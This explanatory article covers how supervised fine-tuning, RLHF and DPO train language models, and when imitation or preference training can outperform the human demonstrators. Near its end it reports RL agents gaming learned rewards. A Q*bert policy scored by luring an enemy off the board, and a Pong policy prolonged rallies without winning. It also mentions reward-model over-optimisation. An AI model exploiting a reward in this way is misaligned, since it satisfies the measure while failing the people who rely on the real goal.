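# Why training on preferences can take a language model beyond the people who wrote its examples

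## Demonstrations, comparisons and reward: how each trains a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To turn it into an assistant, developers can train it further to copy good answers that people wrote. Or they can have a model write several answers, have a judge pick the better ones, and train the model towards the judge's picks. Copying seems to limit the model to the quality of the originals, but judging might not, since people can often recognise when an answer is better than any they would have written. Whether a model gets past its examples that way depends a good deal on how each kind of training changes the probabilities it gives to tokens.

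### Copying demonstrations

The developer first pretrains the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The resulting base model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, a base model asked for the capital of France might just continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

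Take as a running example a prompt that asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. It comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models and set the pattern for much later work. Suppose a contractor writes such a story. The story is a demonstration and the contractor is its demonstrator. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of that story, token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the story, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

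$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the contractor's next word is "cove" and the model gave "cove" a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.7. Pretraining uses the same loss, but here the sum covers only the answer, not the prompt. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a report on a web-research agent, gives the formula with an explicit mask that is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for instructions and tool output.

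The sum has a term for every token the contractor wrote, including dull sentences and mistakes, but none for how good the story is. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models started to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, meaning that the loss on demonstrations held back from training got worse. They trained for sixteen passes anyway, because human ratings of the answers kept improving.

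### Comparisons and the reward model

If the SFT model writes two bear stories, A and B, and a judge prefers A, the record of that choice is a comparison. Any training on such records counts as preference training. A comparison provides very little information per word of text (one choice for two whole stories), but that information is about the stories' overall quality.

To get from choices to something a computer can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the judge's choices reflect the scores with some noise:

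$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula puts all answers on a single scale, so it can't describe a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

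A reward model is a network that learns these scores from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Their labellers ranked between $K=4$ and $K=9$ answers to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so between 6 and 36. The loss was

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

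where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. If the reward model puts the judge's favourite one point ahead, the pair contributes 0.31. One point behind, it contributes 1.31. The team kept all pairs from one ranking together as a single training item, because when they shuffled the pairs into one big pool the reward model overfitted within a single pass. (Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily.)

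The people who compare a model's responses often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With a reward model in hand, no person has to read each new story. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes a story, the reward model gives the whole of it one score, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, for InstructGPT) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring stories become more probable. It is usual to call the model a policy at this stage, meaning a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers to a prompt. The objective is

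$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D$ now stands for the set of prompts. The second part is the KL penalty. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. If the policy has come to write some particular bear story with ten times the probability that the SFT model gave it, the penalty takes $2.3\beta$ off that story's score. Developers pay this price because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. Push its score up far enough and true quality starts to fall, which is over-optimisation.

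To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models and a smaller number from models already trained with PPO, since a team can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the newest policy, fitting a new reward model and training a new policy. In the version finally named InstructGPT, the team also mixed some ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning stage to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks.

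### Direct preference optimisation

The reward model turns out to be optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same comparisons can train the policy directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

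So the best policy takes each story's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the story's score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies a story's odds against its rival by 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

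$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, being a sum over every possible story. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone. Write $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the policy's log-ratio on an answer $y$, scaled by $\beta$. The loss is then

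$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. Each update raises the probability of the preferred story relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The loss can fall even when both stories become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further.

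### Who writes the training text

DPO and RLHF share an objective in theory, but they train on text from different sources. RLHF is on-policy, which means it trains the policy on answers the current model has just written. DPO in its original form is offline, which means it uses a dataset fixed before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model, so the answers start out close to what the policy would write, but they don't change as the policy does.

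It is easy to run this distinction together with the one between copying and judging, because the best-known methods differ on both counts. SFT copies a fixed dataset; RLHF uses judgements of fresh text. All four combinations exist, though:

| | Fixed dataset (offline) | The model's own fresh answers (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | SFT | On-policy distillation |
| Judgements | DPO | RLHF |

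In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the bear story itself, and a stronger teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is still imitation, because no judge expresses a preference, but the student is corrected on its own sentences rather than somebody else's. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) justifies the method on the grounds that a model that has only continued other people's text has had no practice at recovering when its own text goes wrong. It also reports that adding this step between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning.

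### How current pipelines order the stages

Since InstructGPT, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model still writes answers and gets a score for each, but the score comes from an automatic test, such as whether a sum matches the known result or code passes its tests, and doesn't depend on preferences.

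*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI. Training starts with SFT, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning, which is mostly of this checkable kind but includes some general chat. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts, with no KL penalty in the last stage. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the demonstrations.

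The stages don't all change scores in the same direction. The scores here were measured after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter version. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, IFEval tests whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare chat answers with a baseline's.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After a longer run of it |
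|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Mathematics performance improved at every stage. DPO made the model slightly worse at following constraints, but the later stage more than made up for the loss. The longer run erased all of DPO's gains in chat.

Other teams order the training stages differently. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained each of more than ten specialist models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merged them into one by on-policy distillation. For tasks without a simple check, they dropped the single-number reward model and had the policy itself grade answers against written rubrics. Muse Glimmer goes through SFT, then on-policy distillation, then one reinforcement learning stage that combines reward models, automatic checks and task success. *K2-Horizon*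 (2026) used reinforcement learning on specialists in five domains, then returned to SFT to fix weaknesses found in testing.

Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent open reasoning models skip preference training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reports the same for reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards. Preference training is still used because programs can't check some qualities. A program can verify that the bear story stays under 300 words, but a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge whether the friendship with the seal is touching or merely asserted.

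### What "exceeding the demonstrators" can mean

Suppose all forty contractors write the bear story, and a preference-trained model writes one too. The claim that the model exceeds its demonstrators could mean any of these:

- It beats their average answer: its story scores higher than the forty do on average.
- It beats their best answer: the judge prefers its story to the finest of the forty.
- It beats the SFT model: the judge prefers its story to one from the model that learned by copying the contractors.

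Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model estimates an answer to be better than the average demonstration. Training pushes that estimate up, so it is weak evidence by itself. Beating the best human answer is much harder, and testing for it requires either several people's answers to the same prompt or an answer from a writer already known to be the best of them.

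Most published win rates compare the preference-trained model with an SFT model, so they don't show how it compares with people unless someone also measures the SFT model against people. In an invented example, contractors beat the SFT model 70% of the time, and the preference-trained model beats it 65% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the preference-trained model still wins only about 44% of its comparisons with the contractors.

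Ouyang and colleagues took their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline for their win rates. They had used the reward model's scores to choose which SFT model to keep, so the baseline wasn't purely a product of copying. The judges also weren't independent of the demonstrators, because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and did the main evaluations. As a check, OpenAI brought in another group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did.

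## How good a model trained on demonstrations can get

In robotics, where machines have long learned by copying people, it is close to a working rule that an imitator can't outperform its demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) says that the demonstrator's performance typically sets an upper bound on the imitator's. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that learning to predict people is enough in principle to surpass them. The rule holds exactly in the simplest case, when the model fits its demonstrations perfectly, everyone is equally likely to answer any prompt, and the model samples its answers from what it has learned. In practice, all three conditions can fail.

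### Why a perfect copy is only average

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the share of demonstrators who would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Averaged over those demonstrators, the SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; H(p) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, a measure of how varied they are, and training can't change it. The KL term, the same measure as in RLHF's KL penalty, is zero only when the model's probabilities are identical to the demonstrators'. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer, good or bad, the same probability that the demonstrators gave it.

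Suppose 40% of demonstrators answer a question correctly, and the rest split evenly among four wrong answers, 15% each. A model that matches these percentages exactly has a loss of 1.50 on their answers. A much better model, which gives the right answer a probability of 96% and each wrong answer 1%, has a loss of 2.78. Even picking among the five answers at random gives a lower loss, 1.61. SFT on these demonstrations would lower the better model's probability of answering correctly from 96% towards 40%.

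It follows that sampling from a perfect copy gives average quality. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for $k$ demonstrators who are equally likely to answer any prompt. If $R_i$ is the average quality of demonstrator $i$'s answers, the quality of the copy is

$$R_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i.$$

The performance of a model trained on demonstrations is an average of its demonstrators' performance, so at least one demonstrator is as good as the model or better. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, so neither more demonstrations nor a bigger network would take the model past its best demonstrator.

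A model that fits the demonstrations imperfectly has a further problem, because the loss doesn't weigh mistakes by how much they matter. Suppose a contractor writes that the capital of Switzerland is Bern, a small city on the river Aare. If the model gives "Bern" a probability of 10% and "Zurich" 90%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Giving "small" 10% and "compact" 90% adds the same amount, although "Zurich" is a factual error and "compact" is a harmless synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this equal treatment as one reason why likelihood is a poor stand-in for quality. Since most answers contain far more words like "small" than words like "Bern", a good part of what a model learns from SFT is probably phrasing.

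### Taking the likeliest answer

The average-quality result is about sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities, and developers don't have to do that. The usual adjustment is the temperature $\tau$, which changes the probabilities to

$$\pi_\tau(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the probabilities don't change. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer that was most likely to begin with. The table shows how this affects the chance of a correct answer for a perfect copy of the demonstrators above and for a perfect copy of a second group. In the second group, 40% are still right, but 45% share one wrong answer and the other 15% are split among three other wrong answers.

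| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the errors are scattered, lowering the temperature takes the copy from being right 40% of the time to being right every time, without any change to its training data or parameters. If each demonstrator is right on 40% of such questions, the copy then beats all of them. When the demonstrators share one error, lowering the temperature helps a little at first by removing rare mistakes, but lowering it further makes the model reliably wrong.

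Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling amounts to a vote among the demonstrators in which the most popular answer wins. The method can work with a single demonstrator too. If someone knows the answers but makes random mistakes, the right answer will still be the most common one in their data, and a model trained on that data won't make those mistakes if it always picks the most likely answer.

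Voting only works when people give the same answer, though. No two contractors will write the same story about the bear and the seal, so there is no most popular story. A model that takes the most likely token at each step will write a story out of common choices, which should avoid odd mistakes but may well be bland. Stiennon and colleagues found that very low temperatures worked best for their models, which summarised Reddit posts. Even so, judges preferred one large SFT model's summaries to the posters' own only 43% of the time, so the model fell short even of its average demonstrator. On news articles, an SFT model did beat its reference summaries, but those were weak enough that the judges also preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

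### Chess models that outplay their sources

Chess gives a cleaner test, because ratings put the model and its demonstrators on one scale. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of the people who generated its data. They took about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character of the written game record. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data contained each game's moves and result, but no board positions, rules or player ratings.

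Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The team varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, well above any player in their training data, but they managed this only at low temperatures. (The paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the model limited to 1000. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%.) The model limited to 1500 never exceeded that rating.

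To see where the gain came from, the team had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move of the 1000-rated model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time, and if their blunders differ, the sensible move is still the most common one in critical positions.

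Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Variety fell as the rating ceiling rose, as their explanation predicts. This is thin support, since it rests on three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Varied moves also aren't necessarily independent errors, since players can vary their moves in a position with five good ones without making any mistakes.

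The team also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. This shows that the technique carries over to language, but not that any of the models outdid the people whose text it learned from. Zhang and colleagues describe the chess result only as the removal of errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found.

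### Shared mistakes and specialists

People who don't know a subject often believe the same wrong thing about it, as in the right-hand column of the table. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, asked what else could make a model trained on demonstrations better than its sources. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them, and simulated experts who each knew part of the network and wrote short paragraphs about it.

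In the first experiment, 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A small language model (GPT-2) trained on their paragraphs got over 80% right at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the averaging result predicts.

For shared errors, they instead had the experts write mostly about what they knew. To see why that helps, suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 20% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 55% of the time. If each writes nine-tenths of their training text in their own field, a perfect copy sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1 is right 83% of the time ($0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.2$). The proof that a copy is only average assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every prompt, so it doesn't apply here. In the experiment,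 simulated experts who each knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, produced a nearly perfect model, as long as there were enough of them and they kept to their own subjects.

In SFT, assigning prompts to contractors at random restores the assumption and therefore the ceiling, while letting contractors choose topics they know can produce a model better than any of them. Self-selection can also backfire, because the people who write most about a topic aren't always the best informed. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of astrology, where a model that has learned to sound like the specialists will answer questions like an astrologer.

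A model can sometimes recover the correct answer when most attempts at a problem are wrong. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a small model that reads several attempts at a mathematics problem and writes a final solution. After reinforcement learning, it beat a majority vote on all four benchmarks and was better at recovering correct answers that most of the attempts had missed. However, it was trained on problems with known answers, and demonstrations alone don't show which minority answers to trust.

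Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that none of the simulated experts could answer because they required combining facts from two experts' fields. This is similar to asking where a book's author was born when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that person was born. A one-billion-parameter model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed based on which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, it got over 60% right. So a model trained on demonstrations can sometimes give a correct answer that nobody in its data had, but this one did so unreliably, and only after training on 80,000 examples that combined facts within a single field.

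### Copying only the best demonstrations

A simpler way past the average is to throw out the worse answers before training. A perfect copy then has the average quality of the demonstrations the team kept. If quality follows a bell curve and the selection is accurate, keeping the top half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, the top tenth by about 1.75, and the top hundredth by about 2.7. Each further halving of the data raises the average by less, and the top hundredth of InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts would be only 130. Ordinary sampling from a perfect copy still can't beat the best demonstration in the filtered set. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models", a 2023 paper from Meta, similarly claims that the best annotators limit how good a model trained with SFT can get.

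Filtering is common in practice, though often crude. Stiennon and colleagues cut 287,790 Reddit posts to 123,169, mainly by dropping those whose summaries were very short or very long. They did this partly to keep length from affecting their comparisons. A reward model later predicted that the discarded summaries were about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred than the ones they kept.

Evidence from chess suggests that training on better players' games produces a better model. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess model that can play in the style of particular players, includes matches against earlier models. Its base model beat Chess-GPT by an estimated 166 rating points and beat a model from Zhang and colleagues, trained only on games by players rated 1500 or below, by an estimated 363. The two losing models are the same size and use the same format for games, so the rating limit probably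 explains much of the gap between them, although their training also differed in other details.

The same team then fine-tuned its base model separately on the games of 14 leading players. Thirteen of the 14 models became better at predicting their player's moves, but none gained or lost more than 40 points in strength. A record of a grandmaster's moves leaves out the calculation behind them, which may be why copying the moves changed the models' style but little else. The fine-tuning made only two passes over each player's games, so a longer run could have turned out differently.

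Selecting demonstrations also requires a person or a rule to judge which ones are best, and that judgment adds information that the demonstrations don't contain.

### What the model knew already

An SFT model isn't limited to what its contractors know, because it also has what it learned in pretraining. The matching argument applies only to prompts that the demonstrations cover. Nearly everything users ask falls outside the demonstrations, so the loss has no term for it. The model's behaviour on these new prompts depends on how it generalises, which pretraining shapes. A contractor who writes fifty clear, direct answers about cooking and gardening may mostly be teaching the model to answer clearly and directly. The model can then answer a question about tax law in the same manner, using knowledge that the contractor never had.

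Researchers study a version of this called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified mathematical case where earlier work had shown that learning from a random starting point fails. They prove that the student can surpass its teacher when pretraining has already put it close enough to the truth. The student's performance first improves, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias, or consistent errors.

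A common method is to train on the weak teacher's labels only briefly, so that the student learns the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained this way doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. If the teacher's labels and what the student learned earlier are both biased, mixing the two generally leaves a bias, though the student can still be better than the teacher.

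SFT can also move a model away from what it knew. Cunningham points out that fine-tuning shifts a model from predicting everyone who writes on a subject towards predicting a particular group of paid, non-expert contractors, so it may make less use of what specialists wrote. He offers this as a possibility, without measurements. (The opposite mismatch, where contractors state facts that the model never learned, can encourage hallucination.)

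### Which limit is real

A model that imitates its demonstrators can outperform every one of them if they make different mistakes, if they write mostly about what they know, or if pretraining taught it things they don't know. Cunningham distinguishes being better overall than the best single person from being better on each question than whoever is best at that question. Pooling many people's answers can achieve the first but not the second, because changing the temperature of a perfect copy only moves probability among answers that some demonstrator would have given. To meet the second standard, a model has to generalise to answers that no demonstrator gave, as the model that combined two experts' facts sometimes did.

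The main limit is that the loss doesn't distinguish the demonstrators' good answers from their bad ones. Every way of doing better than the average demonstrator therefore depends on something that SFT doesn't reward, and a developer who has only demonstrations can't be sure it is present. The bear story is a hard case for all of these methods because there is no majority answer to find and little specialist knowledge to pool. The surest improvement is to copy the best of the forty contractors, but somebody has to work out who that is first.

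## How comparisons can point beyond the best example

Suppose a judge has ranked the forty contractors' stories about the bear and the seal. A developer could fine-tune a model on the winner alone, but the full ranking also contains information about what makes one story better than another. If stories with two concrete details tend to beat stories with one, and stories with three tend to beat stories with two, then a story with five is probably better still, even if no contractor wrote one. Extra details stop helping at some point, but preference training can follow a trend like this beyond the examples. How far it gets depends on which answers the model can already produce and on whether the scores stay reliable for answers unlike the ones the judge compared.

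### Moving probability towards better answers

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose demonstrators write answers of quality 4, 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities of 2%, 18%, 60% and 20%. An SFT model that copies them perfectly produces answers with an average quality of 2.02. Suppose the reward model is also perfect, so that reward equals quality. With $\beta=1$, multiplying each answer's probability by $e$ raised to its reward gives $0.02\times e^4 = 1.09$ for the best answer and 3.62, 4.43 and 0.54 for the other three. Dividing by the sum of these numbers, 9.68, gives the best answer a new probability of 1.09/9.68, or 11%.

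| | Quality 4 | Quality 3 | Quality 2 | Quality 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 2% | 18% | 60% | 20% | 2.02 |
| $\beta=1$ | 11% | 37% | 46% | 6% | 2.54 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 36% | 44% | 20% | 1% | 3.14 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 | 4.00 |

Lowering the temperature of the same copy wouldn't help. The most common answer here has quality 2, so the average quality would fall to 1.98 at a temperature of 0.5 and approach 2 as the temperature approached zero. The reward, by contrast, can favour a good answer even when it is rare.

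No value of $\beta$ lifts the average above 4, because an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. The probability doesn't have to be large, though. Add an answer of quality 5 to which the SFT model gives one chance in a million, and at $\beta=0.1$ it ends up with 52%. (That is the ideal optimum. A policy that learns from its own samples has to come across the answer first, so it matters how well the reference model covers good answers.)

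The model can produce such answers even if no demonstrator wrote them. A language model writes one token at a time, so one trained to imitate forty contractors gives some probability to a story with one contractor's opening and another's ending. Pretraining adds possibilities that none of the contractors would have thought of. The formula will favour these stories, provided the reward model scores them accurately.

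### A backflip that nobody performed

One round of reweighting can't do much for behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, but several rounds can build on one another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used repeated rounds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody demonstrated a backflip, and it isn't obvious how a person would demonstrate one with a body like that or write a formula that rewards it.

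The robot's policy started out random. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The rest worked much like RLHF for language models, except that the reward model and the policy trained at the same time, and the improving policy supplied new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The task has no official score, so the evidence is a video.

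The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start in other tasks, the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the early comparisons captured only part of good play, and training on them sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

### Scoring play better than any demonstration

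Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible. A policy that maximises such a reward will act much like the demonstrator, mistakes included. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), an algorithm that takes a fixed set of demonstrations and looks for a reward that explains why some rank above others.

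T-REX starts with a list of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. A network gives a reward $r(s)$ to each state $s$, which in a video game means the last few frames on the screen. The score of a demonstration $\tau$ is the sum over its states, and training fits the scores to the ranking:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ preferred to } \tau_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s) - \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)\Big).$$

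To get thousands of training pairs from a dozen demonstrations, T-REX mostly compares short clips and labels the one from the better demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong, but they are right on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on the reward learned from these comparisons.

The team tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 playthroughs of each by a partly trained agent as demonstrations. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The new policy beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, where it scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Breakout, it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32. Behavioural cloning, the game-playing equivalent of SFT, did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

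Brown and colleagues also checked the learned rewards on playthroughs much better than any used in training. The predictions followed the true score closely in five games, but less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Q\*bert the policy still scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, because it learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, so the policy went beyond its examples, but probably not because the reward had captured how to play well.

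Those rankings came from the games' true scores. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the playthroughs instead, their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

### Why rankings narrow down the reward

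In a second 2019 paper, Brown and colleagues worked out what a ranking adds to a demonstration. If a person faces three doors and always takes the first, an observer can infer that the first door is the best, but not whether the second is nearly as good or far worse. Even a reward of zero for every door fits the observation, since every choice is then as good as any other. One comparison between two unequal demonstrations rules out the all-zero reward, and a full ranking of the doors gives their order.

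The same idea has a geometric form. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, and write $\Phi(\tau)$ for the total of each feature over a demonstration. Preferring $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ then means that

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_j) - \Phi(\tau_i)\big) > 0.$$

Each comparison makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and eliminates everything on one side. Under some simplifying assumptions, a random comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons eliminate over 99% of the wrong weights and ten eliminate 99.9%.

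The idea that each comparison rules out half the possible reward weights makes the problem look easier than it is. Two similar demonstrations differ in few features, so comparing them reveals little about the weights on the rest. With thousands of features, even a thousandth of the possible weights can include rewards that fit every comparison so far but score new examples very differently from one another.

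### How accurate the reward has to be

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat its demonstrator. Write $J^*$ for the total reward of the best possible policy and $J_D$ for the demonstrations' average. The condition is

$$J^* - J_D \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is an optimisation error, which measures how much the features the new policy encounters differ from those the best policy encounters. The term $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

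With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula multiplies the reward error by 200. Suppose the best policy earns 90, the demonstrator earns 60 and the optimisation error is 5. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.1 per step, the right side is 25, which is less than the demonstrator's shortfall of 30, so the new policy must do better than the demonstrator. At an error of 0.13, the right side is 31 and the formula no longer guarantees this. A better demonstrator has a smaller shortfall, so the reward has to be more accurate. If the demonstrator earned 80, the reward error would have to be below 0.025.

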